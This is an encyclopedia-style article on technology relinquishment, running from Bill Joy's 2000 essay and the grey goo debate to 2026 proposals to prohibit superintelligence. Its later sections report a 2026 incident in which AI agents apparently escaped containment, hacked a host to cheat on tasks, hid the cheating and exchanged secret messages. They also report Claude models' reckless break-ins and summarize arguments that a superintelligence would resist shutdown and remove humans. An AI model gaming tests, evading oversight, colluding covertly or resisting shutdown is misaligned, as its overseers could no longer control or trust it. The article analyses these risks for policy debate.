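# Technology relinquishment: from Bill Joy's 2000 warning to calls to prohibit superintelligence

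## What relinquishment means and how the dispute began

Technology relinquishment is the choice not to develop a technology, or not to pursue the knowledge behind it, because the people choosing judge it too dangerous. The word owes its present sense to Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems and its chief scientist when *Wired* published his essay *Why the future doesn't need us* in April 2000. Joy (2000) wrote that the only realistic course was "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous" by limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge. He had three fields in mind, usually abbreviated GNR: genetics, nanotechnology (building things at the scale of molecules) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines.

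Many people who shared Joy's expectations about these fields rejected his remedy as impossible, harmful, or both. Most examples in the early exchanges came from nanotechnology, but since 2023 the argument has been mainly about AI.

### The dangers at issue

Self-replication is the ability of an organism or machine to make copies of itself. If a machine and each of its copies take one hour to build another, there are 2^*t* machines after *t* hours, or about 17 million after one day and about 280 trillion after two. This growth continues only while raw material and energy last, so the danger depends largely on whether the machines could get both from the open environment, as bacteria do. If they could, a single release would be enough to start the growth. Joy contrasted this with a bomb, which goes off only once. The extreme case is "gray goo", in which tiny replicators consume the living world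 and turn it into more of themselves. It is called "global ecophagy" in technical literature such as *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

Superintelligence means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It lies beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) describes as AI that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including ones new to it. The summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, applies the word "superintelligence" to any system that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. That definition is close to Sotala and Yampolskiy's AGI and much easier to meet than the first one, so two people who both favour "a ban on superintelligence"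 can want quite different laws.

AI also has a replication problem. Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out that AGI might be expensive to develop but cheap to copy, so it could spread quickly once built. They also described recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI that crosses some threshold of ability improves its own software, then uses the gains to improve it again.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Sotala and Yampolskiy used the term more narrowly, for extinction alone, and used "catastrophic risk" for serious worldwide harm with ten million deaths or more. The distinction matters to supporters of relinquishment because people can learn from a catastrophe only if enough of them survive with working institutions. Joy wrote of gray goo that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents", whereas ordinary engineering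 tolerates accidents and improves by learning from them.

### Four ways of giving something up

Suppose a society never wants to encounter a nanomachine that can gather material outdoors and build copies of itself. It has at least four options, and people in this debate often switch between them without noticing.

Relinquishment could mean giving up technology altogether, so that nobody would have the laboratories to build a dangerous machine. This was roughly the wish of Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years and whose manifesto attacked industrial society as a whole. Joy quoted a long passage by Kaczynski and admitted that he saw some merit in its reasoning, but stressed that he was not a Luddite, an enemy of machinery.

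Broad relinquishment would mean giving up nanotechnology altogether. That would prevent self-replicating machines, but also nanoscale medicine and the molecular electronics that Joy expected to keep computers improving for another 30 years.

A society could give up only the design of machines that can copy themselves in the wild, and its laboratories would go on making nanoscale materials and drugs. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, Joy's best-known opponent, calls this fine-grained relinquishment.

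Another option is to wait, and not build the replicator until, say, a defence against runaway copies has passed its tests. How restrictive this is depends on the condition. Joy thought that any shield strong enough to stop dangerous replicators would be about as dangerous as they were, so for someone who agrees with him, waiting for the shield means giving up the device.

Joy's own position is hard to place. His phrases "certain kinds of knowledge" and "certain GNR technologies" suggest he meant particular devices, but he also wrote of the three fields as a single danger and doubted that anyone could separate their commercial uses from their military ones. His critics could therefore answer the broad version while his defenders held to the narrow one. Joy recognized that the narrow version would be harder to verify, writing that the difficulty of checking grows with the difficulty of telling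 forbidden work from permitted work. If a country has given up nanotechnology altogether, any working nanotechnology laboratory is a violation. If it has given up only the replicator, an inspector has to go inside and understand what the staff are doing. Fine-grained relinquishment therefore preserves more of a technology's benefits but requires more inspection.

The same distinctions apply if the device is a superintelligent AI instead of a nanomachine. Giving up technology as such would mean no computers. Giving up the field would mean no AI research of any kind, including research on systems that read medical scans. Giving up the device would let research continue but stop short of superintelligence, or of particular abilities that seem to lead to it. The proposal from Sanders and Casar mostly takes this last approach. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar,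 Sanders* (2026), Casar stressed that it would not pause all AI systems and said he looked forward to medical breakthroughs from the technology. The proposal's list of forbidden abilities includes deceiving humans and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

The draft text of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, is an example of waiting. It would bar anyone from building new data centers until Congress had passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. The draft contains no judgement that data centers are wrong in themselves.

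A prohibition is a legal ban that lasts until somebody lifts it, with or without stated conditions for doing so. A moratorium, or pause, is meant from the start to be temporary, so a six-month moratorium ends even if nobody acts. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with dangerous technologies, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. According to the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban*, the prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that the work can go ahead "safely and controllably" and the public is firmly in favour. The proposal falls between relinquishment and delay, because a supporter who expects scientists to agree within five years is accepting a delay, while one who thinks they never will is accepting a permanent ban.

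Supporters of a related policy, differential technological development, want to slow dangerous technologies without banning them and speed up protective ones, so that a defence against the replicator exists before the replicator does.

### The predictions Joy was answering

Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a technology conference and listened to him argue with the philosopher John Searle about whether humans would become robots or fuse with them. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book. Joy had heard such talk before and considered it science fiction, but he changed his mind after hearing it from an engineer he respected.

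Kurzweil belongs to two overlapping groups that supplied most of Joy's opponents. Transhumanists favour using technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death. Singularitarians expect smarter-than-human intelligence to transform the world, and want to help bring that about well. "Singularity" has several meanings. Kurzweil's, as a reviewer for the Cato Institute explained it, is the merger of human and artificial intelligence in about 2045, with people adding computing power millions of times beyond what biology gives them. Belonging to either group does not determine what a person thinks of the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*, also wrote the line, quoted by Sotala and Yampolskiy, that an AI may neither hate you nor love you and still have another use for your atoms.

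Joy's essay drew on three books. The oldest was *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which the engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", molecular machines that would build almost anything cheaply and, with the help of AI, cure almost any disease. The idea of gray goo comes from his warning that tough artificial "bacteria" might spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. He wanted a defensive system of nanomachines that would act as an immune system for the planet. He did not think stopping was an option. Foresight International's review, *Engines of Creation, Doubleday, New York, 1986*, summarized his view as being that competition drives technology forward and nobody can slow it, so people must get better at foresight.

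The roboticist Hans Moravec, a founder of Carnegie Mellon University's large robotics programme, foresaw a gloomier outcome but was calm about it. In *Robot* (1999) he wrote that after a land bridge joined the Americas, placental mammals from the north wiped out nearly all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He argued that in a completely free market robots would do the same to people, by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. Taxes on robot industries might keep humans comfortable for a long while, but Joy read him as saying that robots would eventually succeed us.

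Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) was the hopeful one, predicting that humans would gain something near immortality by gradually merging with their machines. Joy quotes him as putting humanity's chance of "making it through" at better than even, while adding that people had always accused him of being an optimist. This did not reassure Joy. He accepted much of what the three men predicted, including machines by 2030 a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, but disputed that people had to go along with it.

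Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers quite likely within 20 years, but in 2026 nobody has built one. In Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler called the grey goo scenario "an obsolete distraction", though he still thought advanced nanotechnology a serious concern. Joy's prediction about intelligent machines has held up better. In March 2000, The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* doubted that a robotic world was possible in our lifetimes, and wondered whether someone might one day prove that a machine cannot be more intelligent than its inventor. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that the hardest part of building systems smarter than humans was probably already done. *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Wang gave most weight to the AI-assisted proof of the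 Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that had stood for 167 years. This difference is a large part of why the dispute Joy began over three fields is now about intelligent machines.

### The dispute in dates

- March 2000: Joy's essay appears in the April issue of *Wired*. The Register complains that "sensationalists" have pounced on the Kaczynski quotation.
- October 2000: Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replies that the technologies are inevitable and asks for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. The transhumanist philosopher Max More writes a sharper reply, *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*.
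- June 2004: Drexler and Chris Phoenix publish a paper on safe molecular manufacturing, which, according to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* (2004), answers an "overactive fear" of grey goo.
- December 2014: Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey of responses to the risk from AGI appears. For the medium term they count regulation and merging with machines among the most promising.
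- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
- October 2025: The same institute publishes its statement on prohibiting superintelligence. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio sign it, as do Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson.
- March 2026: Sanders drafts his moratorium on new data centers.
- First half of September 2026: Sanders and Casar announce their bill. Sanders is the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). In Britain more than 70 lawmakers from the House of Commons and the House of Lords ask Andy Burnham's government to back a ban proposed by Alex Sobel, and the government declines, as Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports.
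- 22 to 24 September 2026: President Donald Trump tells the United Nations General Assembly that he opposes a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Sanders and Casar publish their bill the next day. It faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, reports Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.
- November 2026: Casar posts "Ban RSI" and proposes a shorter bill against recursive self-improvement alone, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Wang's essay appears on 22 November, and lawmakers who want a ban quote it within hours.

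### Where the sides part

Both sides in 2000 expected powerful and dangerous machines, and both sides in 2026 mostly do too. They disagree on three points.

One question is whether people have ever given up a technology that they could have had and that offered them an advantage. Joy cited the United States' unilateral decision to stop developing biological weapons. More pointed to the spread of nuclear weapons, which governments failed to prevent even though the weapons are terrifying and relatively easy to detect.

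Another question is whether anyone could enforce a ban on superintelligence. That depends largely on verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that they are each keeping it. Joy called verification difficult but not unsolvable, while The Register's writer thought Joy's scheme was impractical. Neither had to consider a technology that consists largely of software and is developed by companies competing to improve it.

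People object to building superintelligence on two different grounds. The hubris objection is that it oversteps the proper limits of human beings, whatever the odds of harm. The risk objection is that it is too likely to cause great harm, so this objection would lapse if someone removed the danger. Joy used both. He cited estimates of the chance of extinction, and he also said that his grandmother, a nurse for almost 70 years, would think it very arrogant for people to design their own robotic replacements. Proof of safety would answer the estimates, but it is much less clear that it would have answered his grandmother's objection.

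## Bill Joy's case for giving up dangerous technologies

Joy was an engineer who had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, helped design three microprocessors, and spent 20 years trying to make computers reliable, a goal he thought was still a long way off. "My personal experience suggests we tend to overestimate our design abilities," he wrote. Much of his essay asks what happens when people with such limited abilities build things that copy themselves.

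### From the hotel bar to the essay

Joy had known about the dangers of nanotechnology for more than ten years. At a conference in 1989 he told an audience of nanotechnologists that they could not simply do their science and ignore the ethics. Physicists then persuaded him that the technology might not work, or at least not soon, and he went back to software.

Kurzweil's prediction in the hotel bar in 1998 reopened the question. Searle replied that people could not become robots, because robots could not be conscious. Even if Searle was right, a machine without consciousness could still displace people or copy itself out of control. Then, in the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told Joy that circuits using single molecules had become practical. Joy had expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, to run out around 2010. He now expected it to last another 30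 years. At one doubling every 18 months, computing power would double 20 times and grow by a factor of slightly over a million (2^20), the figure Joy used for the machines of 2030.

The passage that troubled Joy most was in Kurzweil's book. Kurzweil quoted it at length and named the author only on the next page, so readers weighed the reasoning before learning that it was Kaczynski's. Kaczynski supposed that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can. People then either let the machines make the decisions or keep control themselves. In the first case, he thought, people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until the system was too complex for anyone to run and switching it off would amount to suicide. This would happen without anyone deliberately handing over power or the machines seizing it. In the second case,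 a small elite would hold control and no longer need anyone else's work. A ruthless elite might kill everyone else, and a humane one might lower the birth rate until most of humanity died out. The kindest would look after people as if they were domestic animals.

One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt he could easily have been the next target. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but still felt "compelled to confront" the reasoning. He began showing friends the passage and watching them discover who had written it. He also flew to Los Angeles to ask Danny Hillis, who had co-founded a supercomputer company, about Kurzweil's merger of humans and robots. Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis seemed at peace with this, but it is quite close to the dependence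 Kaczynski had described, which nobody resists because each step is small.

In the interview *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (Reiss, 2003), Joy said he wished that people reading the essay on the web could tell more easily when he was speaking and when he was quoting Kaczynski, the Unabomber. The quotation also fits awkwardly with the rest of the essay, because Joy's case for relinquishment is mostly about accidents, terrorists and self-copying machines. Kaczynski's argument about dependence requires none of these and would apply even to machines that worked perfectly, so a reader can accept either argument and reject the other.

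### The argument step by step

Joy did not set out his case as a list, but it runs roughly as follows.

1. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics can all produce things that copy themselves. One small release can therefore do enormous damage, and nobody may be able to call it back.
2. Making these things will take knowledge and not much else. Nuclear weapons required materials that were almost impossible to get, as well as closely guarded information. Joy expected individuals and small groups to be able to misuse the new technologies without rare materials or large facilities, and called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".
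3. Companies are developing these technologies for profit, whereas governments developed the weapons of the twentieth century, largely in their own laboratories. Companies competing for very large markets have strong reasons to go on, and nobody earns anything by publicising the dangers.
4. Defences will come too late, or will be as dangerous as the things they defend against.
5. Nobody can take an idea back. People have to mine and refine uranium, but anyone can copy a design. The breakthrough to uncontrolled self-replication could also come as suddenly as the first cloned mammal did, so a society that waits for proof may wait too long.
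6. The only realistic course is therefore to limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous, "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Joy's case depends mostly on his claim about small groups. In *Killjoy*, an April 2000 interview with Salon, he said that he was not worried about commercial companies. He could conceive of managing the danger, with difficulty, if many companies had the means of disaster in their laboratories, but not if every person in the world had them. He pointed out that in the nuclear age only two governments had been able to destroy civilisation. If making a plague turns out to still require a well-equipped institution, the danger remains, but it is much more like the ones that states already know how to handle, and the case for limiting knowledge itself is weaker.

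The weakest step in Joy's argument is his case against defences. He borrowed a remark by the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke about missile defence, that a total shield might be possible in a century or so but would produce weapons so terrible that nobody would bother with missiles. He added that Drexler's nanotechnological immune system might develop an autoimmune disorder and attack the living world it was meant to protect. That is a real argument about nanotechnology, but for genetics and robotics he wrote only that similar difficulties apply. A vaccine is a defence against an engineered plague, and it is hard to see how it could be as dangerous as the plague. It might well arrive too late, but that is a different problem, which money and preparation could reduce. Joy also considered escaping into space, and objected that most people would be left on Earth and that the emigrants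 might take the dangers with them. Since he reached relinquishment by ruling out the alternatives, his conclusion is only as strong as his case against defences in each of the three fields.

Joy also had to show that the danger was large enough to justify giving something up, and for this he relied on other people's estimates. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more. Leslie thought the risk was substantially higher for anyone who accepts the doomsday argument, according to which people should be reluctant to believe they are among the very earliest humans who will ever live, and should therefore think a long and populous future less likely. Joy set this beside Kurzweil's "better than even" chance of survival. Both figures are informed guesses rather than measurements. Joy gave neither a time limit, and Leslie's covers extinction in general.

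The argument can survive quite large errors in these risk estimates. Joy recounts that before the first atomic test, a revised calculation put the chance that the explosion would set fire to the atmosphere at three in a million. According to Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, the physicist Arthur Compton suggested that if the risk was about that high or higher, it would be better to lose the war to the Nazis. Leslie's estimate of 30 per cent is 100,000 times higher. Even if he was too pessimistic by a factor of a thousand, the risk would still be 100 times Compton's limit.

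### How much Joy asked people to give up

Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, agreed with Joy that the threats were real, but he understood the remedy as global relinquishment of "emerging bio-, info- and nanotechnologies" and called it quixotic. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, which the nanotechnology researchers Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle published in 2004, likewise describes Joy as wanting to block research on molecular nanotechnology. The Register, one of the first outlets to review the essay, interpreted his proposal as covering only "certain technologies".

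The essay mostly supports The Register. Joy would have had no reason to write "too dangerous" if he had wanted to give up all three fields. He also did not want to abandon genetic engineering. He wrote that golden rice, which is genetically engineered to contain vitamin A, was "probably a good thing" if developed with proper care and respect for the dangers of moving genes between species. His major concern with the field was that it gives people the power to create a "White Plague". The term comes from a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist, deranged by the murder of his family, releases a disease in revenge. Joy remarked that the world was lucky Kaczynski had been a mathematician rather than a molecular biologist. He also wrote that if people could agree on what they wanted, they might then understand "what we can and should relinquish", so in 2000 he did not think anyone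 yet knew which technologies to give up.

The best evidence that Joy wanted to give up whole fields is his remark "I won't work on nanotechnology", made in a talk at the headquarters of the National Science Foundation in May 2000 (Jackson, 2000, *Sun's Bill Joy doubts good things will come in small packages*). But this was a decision about his own career, and in the same talk he granted that nanotechnology promised great benefits and suggested limiting some research.

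Joy asked for a partial limit without making clear where it should fall or what kind it should be. He told Salon that something had to be restricted, whether people's actions, the information or the tools. He raised the idea of secret patents, which would let a company study a dangerous virus and own the results without publishing them, but admitted that he did not see how anyone could enforce a largely secret patent. In his 2000 essay he had wanted an inspection regime on an unprecedented scale. In 2003, however, he told Reiss that he was not asking the government to do it, and that scientists should police themselves under something like a Hippocratic oath.

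He seems to have known that this was a gap. He told Reiss that the essay would have been less striking if it had proposed a set of solutions, and that he had published a short list of suggestions in the *Washington Post* soon afterwards, which got less attention than he wished. He had also written two book manuscripts. The first was a wake-up call, which he thought nobody needed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The second was meant to set out what to do, but he held it back because he was not satisfied with his prescriptions. In an interview for *How much do we need to know?* (Huang, 2006), he still argued that society should withhold information and tools that would make ill-intentioned people far more powerful than individuals had ever been. His venture-capital firm had announced a $200 million initiative that year, which Huang described as Joy turning the message into action.

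Freitas and Merkle emphasized another line from the 2003 interview, in which Joy said that people should do everything possible to give "the good guys a head start", and wrote that he had "finally admitted" it. Joy evidently did not regard it as a retreat, since he said in the same interview that he stood by everything he had written. But Freitas and Merkle have a point, because a head start is only worth having if defence can work, and in 2000 Joy had argued that it could not.

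Joy is partly to blame for the broader reading because he did not say exactly which technologies were too dangerous, and lawmakers would need that list to write a ban.

### Assemblers and grey goo

Joy expected assemblers within 20 years, but they had not arrived by 2020. He may have been wrong only about the date. Freitas, then a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, was the first to examine the danger in detail. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000) cited Joy's essay as one of the discussions that had made the analysis necessary.

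Freitas started with the fastest case, estimating that the smallest machine able to live off all kinds of living matter would have about 70 million atoms and a mass *M*₀ of 1.7 × 10^−18 kg, and that it might copy itself in τ = 100 seconds. If growth is perfectly exponential, the total mass after time *t* is *M*₀e^(*t*/τ). The living world contains enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10^15 kg of such machines, so reaching that mass would take τ ln(1.2 × 10^15 / *M*₀), or about 76τ. This is a little over two hours, far less than the "days" in Drexler's original warning.

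Freitas then asked what would slow the replicators down. Travel time would slow them only a little. Replicators drifting on the wind from a single release would need about a month to cover the Earth, but releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut this to 40 minutes. Heat would limit them much more. Freitas assumed that rebuilding living matter into machines would give off about 100 megajoules per kilogram, so a fast swarm would produce enough heat for satellites to detect. A swarm growing slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, roughly the level at which he thought climatologists would notice at once, would need about 20 months to finish. He concluded that people would get early warning in every case he examined.

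Freitas also considered airborne replicators that live on sunlight and carbon dioxide. He calculated that they would cover the sky about three and a half hours after blocking a detectable 1 per cent of the light, although more sensitive dust monitors might pick them up sooner. His remedy was a fleet of defensive nanorobots, weighing 88,000 tonnes in all, that would launch from a million sites and sweep the air with a very fine net. This is the kind of shield that Joy had ruled out. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Joy replied late in 2000 that such a defence looked "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone deploying it. Freitas had partly met this objection by designing nanorobots that cannot copy themselves, so they could not multiply out of control. But the warning would be useful only if someone had already built them, using mature nanotechnology,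 so the two men were really disagreeing about whether the people defending against replicators would have the technology first.

Joy's claim that grey goo could come from "a simple laboratory accident" was weaker. Freitas thought this highly unlikely, because a machine that can consume anything would take a long and deliberate design effort. Freitas and Merkle quote the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which listed five abilities that the machine would have to combine in one tiny package: moving around, protecting itself with a shell, carrying its own blueprints and the computers to read them, breaking down whatever chemicals it met, and building new machines from the result. The tiny fabricators in a nanotechnological factory would have only the last of these, and would be inert once unplugged. Chris Phoenix and Drexler added in 2004 that such factories need no self-copying machines.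 In Times Higher Education that June, Drexler said that factories without them would be simpler and more efficient, and that talk of grey goo had hindered rational debate about more serious issues.

This also undermines what Joy said about commerce, at least for nanotechnology. Companies want productive factories, and a replicator that roams the countryside has essentially no commercial value, so competition does not push anyone towards building it. Deliberate misuse is still a risk. The Center worried about irresponsible hobbyists like those who release computer viruses, which is fairly close to Joy's fear of "crazy people". The engineers who did most to deflate fears of grey goo still supported restrictions. Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on artificial machines that forage and copy themselves on their own, but would allow software simulations to continue. Phoenix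 and Drexler wrote that building anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine "can and should be prohibited".

### Intelligent robots by 2030

Joy wrote that advances in computing power seemed to make an intelligent robot possible by 2030. With four years left, the intelligence part looks very good for a forecast made in 2000. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, noted that AI passed the bar exam by March 2023, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024 and gold a year later, and then helped write new mathematical proofs. Claude Mythos, a model from Anthropic, the AI company Clark co-founded, later found previously unknown flaws in software.

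Joy was less accurate about how it would happen. He imagined personal computers a million times as powerful as those of 2000, but by 2003 he was telling Reiss that Moore's law might end around 2014. A handful of companies run the leading AI systems of 2026 in data centres. By Joy's standard, managing this situation is difficult but conceivable.

He also thought that an intelligent robot would be only a small step from a robot species, meaning robots that make evolved copies of themselves. No robot does this, and AI systems copy themselves only as software. Joy was worried about replication in the physical world. He said that replication inside computers was a nuisance that at worst disabled a machine or took down a network, but he was thinking of the computer viruses of 2000. Copies of a program that can find unknown flaws in other software are much more worrying, and the essay now seems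 too relaxed on this point.

### Plagues within reach of individuals

Joy told Salon that within 20 or 30 years, and probably sooner, people would own computers that could manufacture whatever they designed, and "crazy people" would use them to design and build new diseases. No such home computer exists in 2026, but the information has spread much as he expected. Hughes noted in 2007 that the genomes of influenza, plague, anthrax and SARS were already public. He also described an accident of the sort Joy feared, in which Australian researchers trying to make a viral contraceptive for mice produced a mousepox virus that killed all the mice.

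Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of whether knowledge is enough, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The tasks modelled making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants worked alone and without instructions to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus of the kind used in gene therapy. Half of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other half also had the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters for dangerous requests switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know who was in which group.

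Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily explain the difference. More of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), and they got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

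This counts against Joy's claim that "knowledge alone" will be enough, since manual skill and watching somebody else do the work also mattered. But it is weaker evidence than it first appears. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, and so few people finished that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They warned against using the result as an estimate of the worst case, and the models they tested are now more than a year old. On the other hand, they made the task easier than it would be for a real attacker by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying the DNA work and never asking anyone to join the steps into one continuous project.

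Perhaps the most uncomfortable result is that nine people finished, five of them with only the internet and a well-stocked laboratory. On average the novices failed, which is what matters for most policy questions, but Joy's argument was about the rare person who succeeds and wants to do harm. A study of 153 volunteers in Massachusetts cannot show how rare that person is.

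## The case for prohibiting superintelligence

Joy feared individuals with too much knowledge, while the people who now want to prohibit superintelligence fear a handful of companies whose aims are public. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that his company was beginning to aim beyond AGI at superintelligence. A few months later, Meta put its AI work under the name Meta Superintelligence Labs.

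Campaigners argue that nobody knows how to control a system that outthinks everyone, and that people might not survive the first bad failure to learn from it. They also argue that no company can stop alone because its competitors would carry on. They conclude that governments must ban superintelligence for everybody at once.

### Nobody knows how to control it

The fullest version of the argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky had rejected relinquishment in the early 2000s. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with methods and understanding at all like today's, but they do not claim that a safe superintelligence is impossible.

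Yudkowsky and Soares begin by arguing that companies grow AI rather than craft it. Engineers do not write a modern system line by line, but write a procedure that repeatedly nudges each of an enormous collection of numbers in whichever direction makes the system's output slightly better by some measure. They can look at every number, but they cannot tell from the numbers what the system is disposed to do, so they cannot check its aims the way they would check a blueprint.

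Training on long and difficult tasks also makes a system persistent, because a system that gives up at the first obstacle scores badly. Yudkowsky and Soares call this persistence "wanting". They use the word to describe how a system behaves, whether or not it feels anything, as when a chess program defends its queen.

The system may end up with goals its trainers did not intend. The book's main comparison is with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who ate energy-rich food, which gave humans a taste for sweetness. People later invented sweeteners that contain no energy. The mismatch between the taste and its biological purpose became obvious only once people had this technology. An AI might likewise behave well throughout its training and then do something quite different once it had new abilities.

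More matter, energy and computing power would help a superintelligence achieve almost any odd set of aims, and people are using all three. People might also try to switch it off or build a rival. It would therefore have reasons to remove them even without malice. Yudkowsky and Soares cannot say how it would win, but a beginner playing a strong chess program can be sure of losing without knowing how.

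The argument relies mainly on the comparison with evolution, which is disputable. Unlike evolution, AI companies test their systems constantly and retrain them when they dislike the results, which is much closer to breeding dogs than to natural selection. Dog breeders get roughly the animals they want, but they are also smarter than dogs, and the argument is about what happens when developers are no longer smarter than their systems.

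Events in 2026 give some support to the first half of the argument. In July, more than a thousand OpenAI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. Axios reports that they tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office added, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, that the agents sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages, including "We should obey collective", and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

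These agents had learned to complete the task, but they did so in a way that defeated its purpose, which is the sort of gap between training and result that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Their behavior is much weaker evidence for the second half of the argument, since the agents were seeking exam answers and people eventually caught them. Anthropic has also disclosed break-ins by its Claude models. Its own review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), found that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly but had not tried to conceal anything.

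### One failure might be final

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the development of AI into the time before a system could kill everyone and the time after. Engineers can learn from their mistakes before that point, but after it their method of control has to work on the first try, on a system more capable than any they have tested it on. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground for years but cannot reach to repair. They also draw on nuclear reactors, where events can get out of control faster than the operators can respond, and on computer security, where an intelligent opponent looks for whatever the designers overlooked.

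Supporters of a ban do not want to wait for proof. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Miotti founded ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted the bill Alex Sobel brought to the British parliament. Introducing the bill, Sobel said superintelligence would be "an entity in its own right", able to improve and copy itself and to resist attempts to shut it down (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). If he is right, a government that waited until superintelligence existed would be unable to enforce a ban.

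Some supporters of a ban do not rely on the argument that the harm would be irreversible. According to Roll Call, Sanders told reporters that he feared a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. People recovered from both, and after Chernobyl most countries with nuclear power tightened their rules and kept their reactors. A danger of that size supports strict regulation, but the case for a permanent ban also requires the claim that the failure could be unrecoverable or that nobody will ever learn to prevent it.

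Supporters also differ on how likely disaster has to be to justify a prohibition. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain of it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell speaks only of "a significant chance" of human extinction, and attributes that estimate to the developers. Someone who thought the chance was one in twenty could accept Russell's argument and still think Yudkowsky and Soares's book badly overconfident.

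### No company can stop alone

Suppose two companies are building superintelligence, and both would prefer that neither did. Each reasons that if it stops while the other continues, the danger will remain and it will lose the market. If the other stops, it will win the whole market by continuing. Whatever the other does, each company does better by continuing, so both continue. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the usual remedy is an outside authority that can bind both companies.

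Adding careful companies does not help much either. If five companies each build a superintelligence and each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping control of it, the chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent, provided that their failures are independent. Because the companies use similar methods, their failures would probably tend to happen together, which would put the risk between 10 and 41 per cent. It cannot be lower than the risk at the least careful company.

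The case for prohibition rests partly on the companies' record of voluntary promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cites a 2023 commitment by Anthropic to pause scaling or delay new models if they outran its safeguards, and 2025 statements by Meta and OpenAI that they would stop under similar conditions. The office says none of the three has taken meaningful steps to back up its words. This is a politician's judgement of conditional promises, and the companies would presumably say that the conditions have not arisen. But each company decides for itself whether they have, and Casar objected that no other industry works according to its own tolerance for risk.

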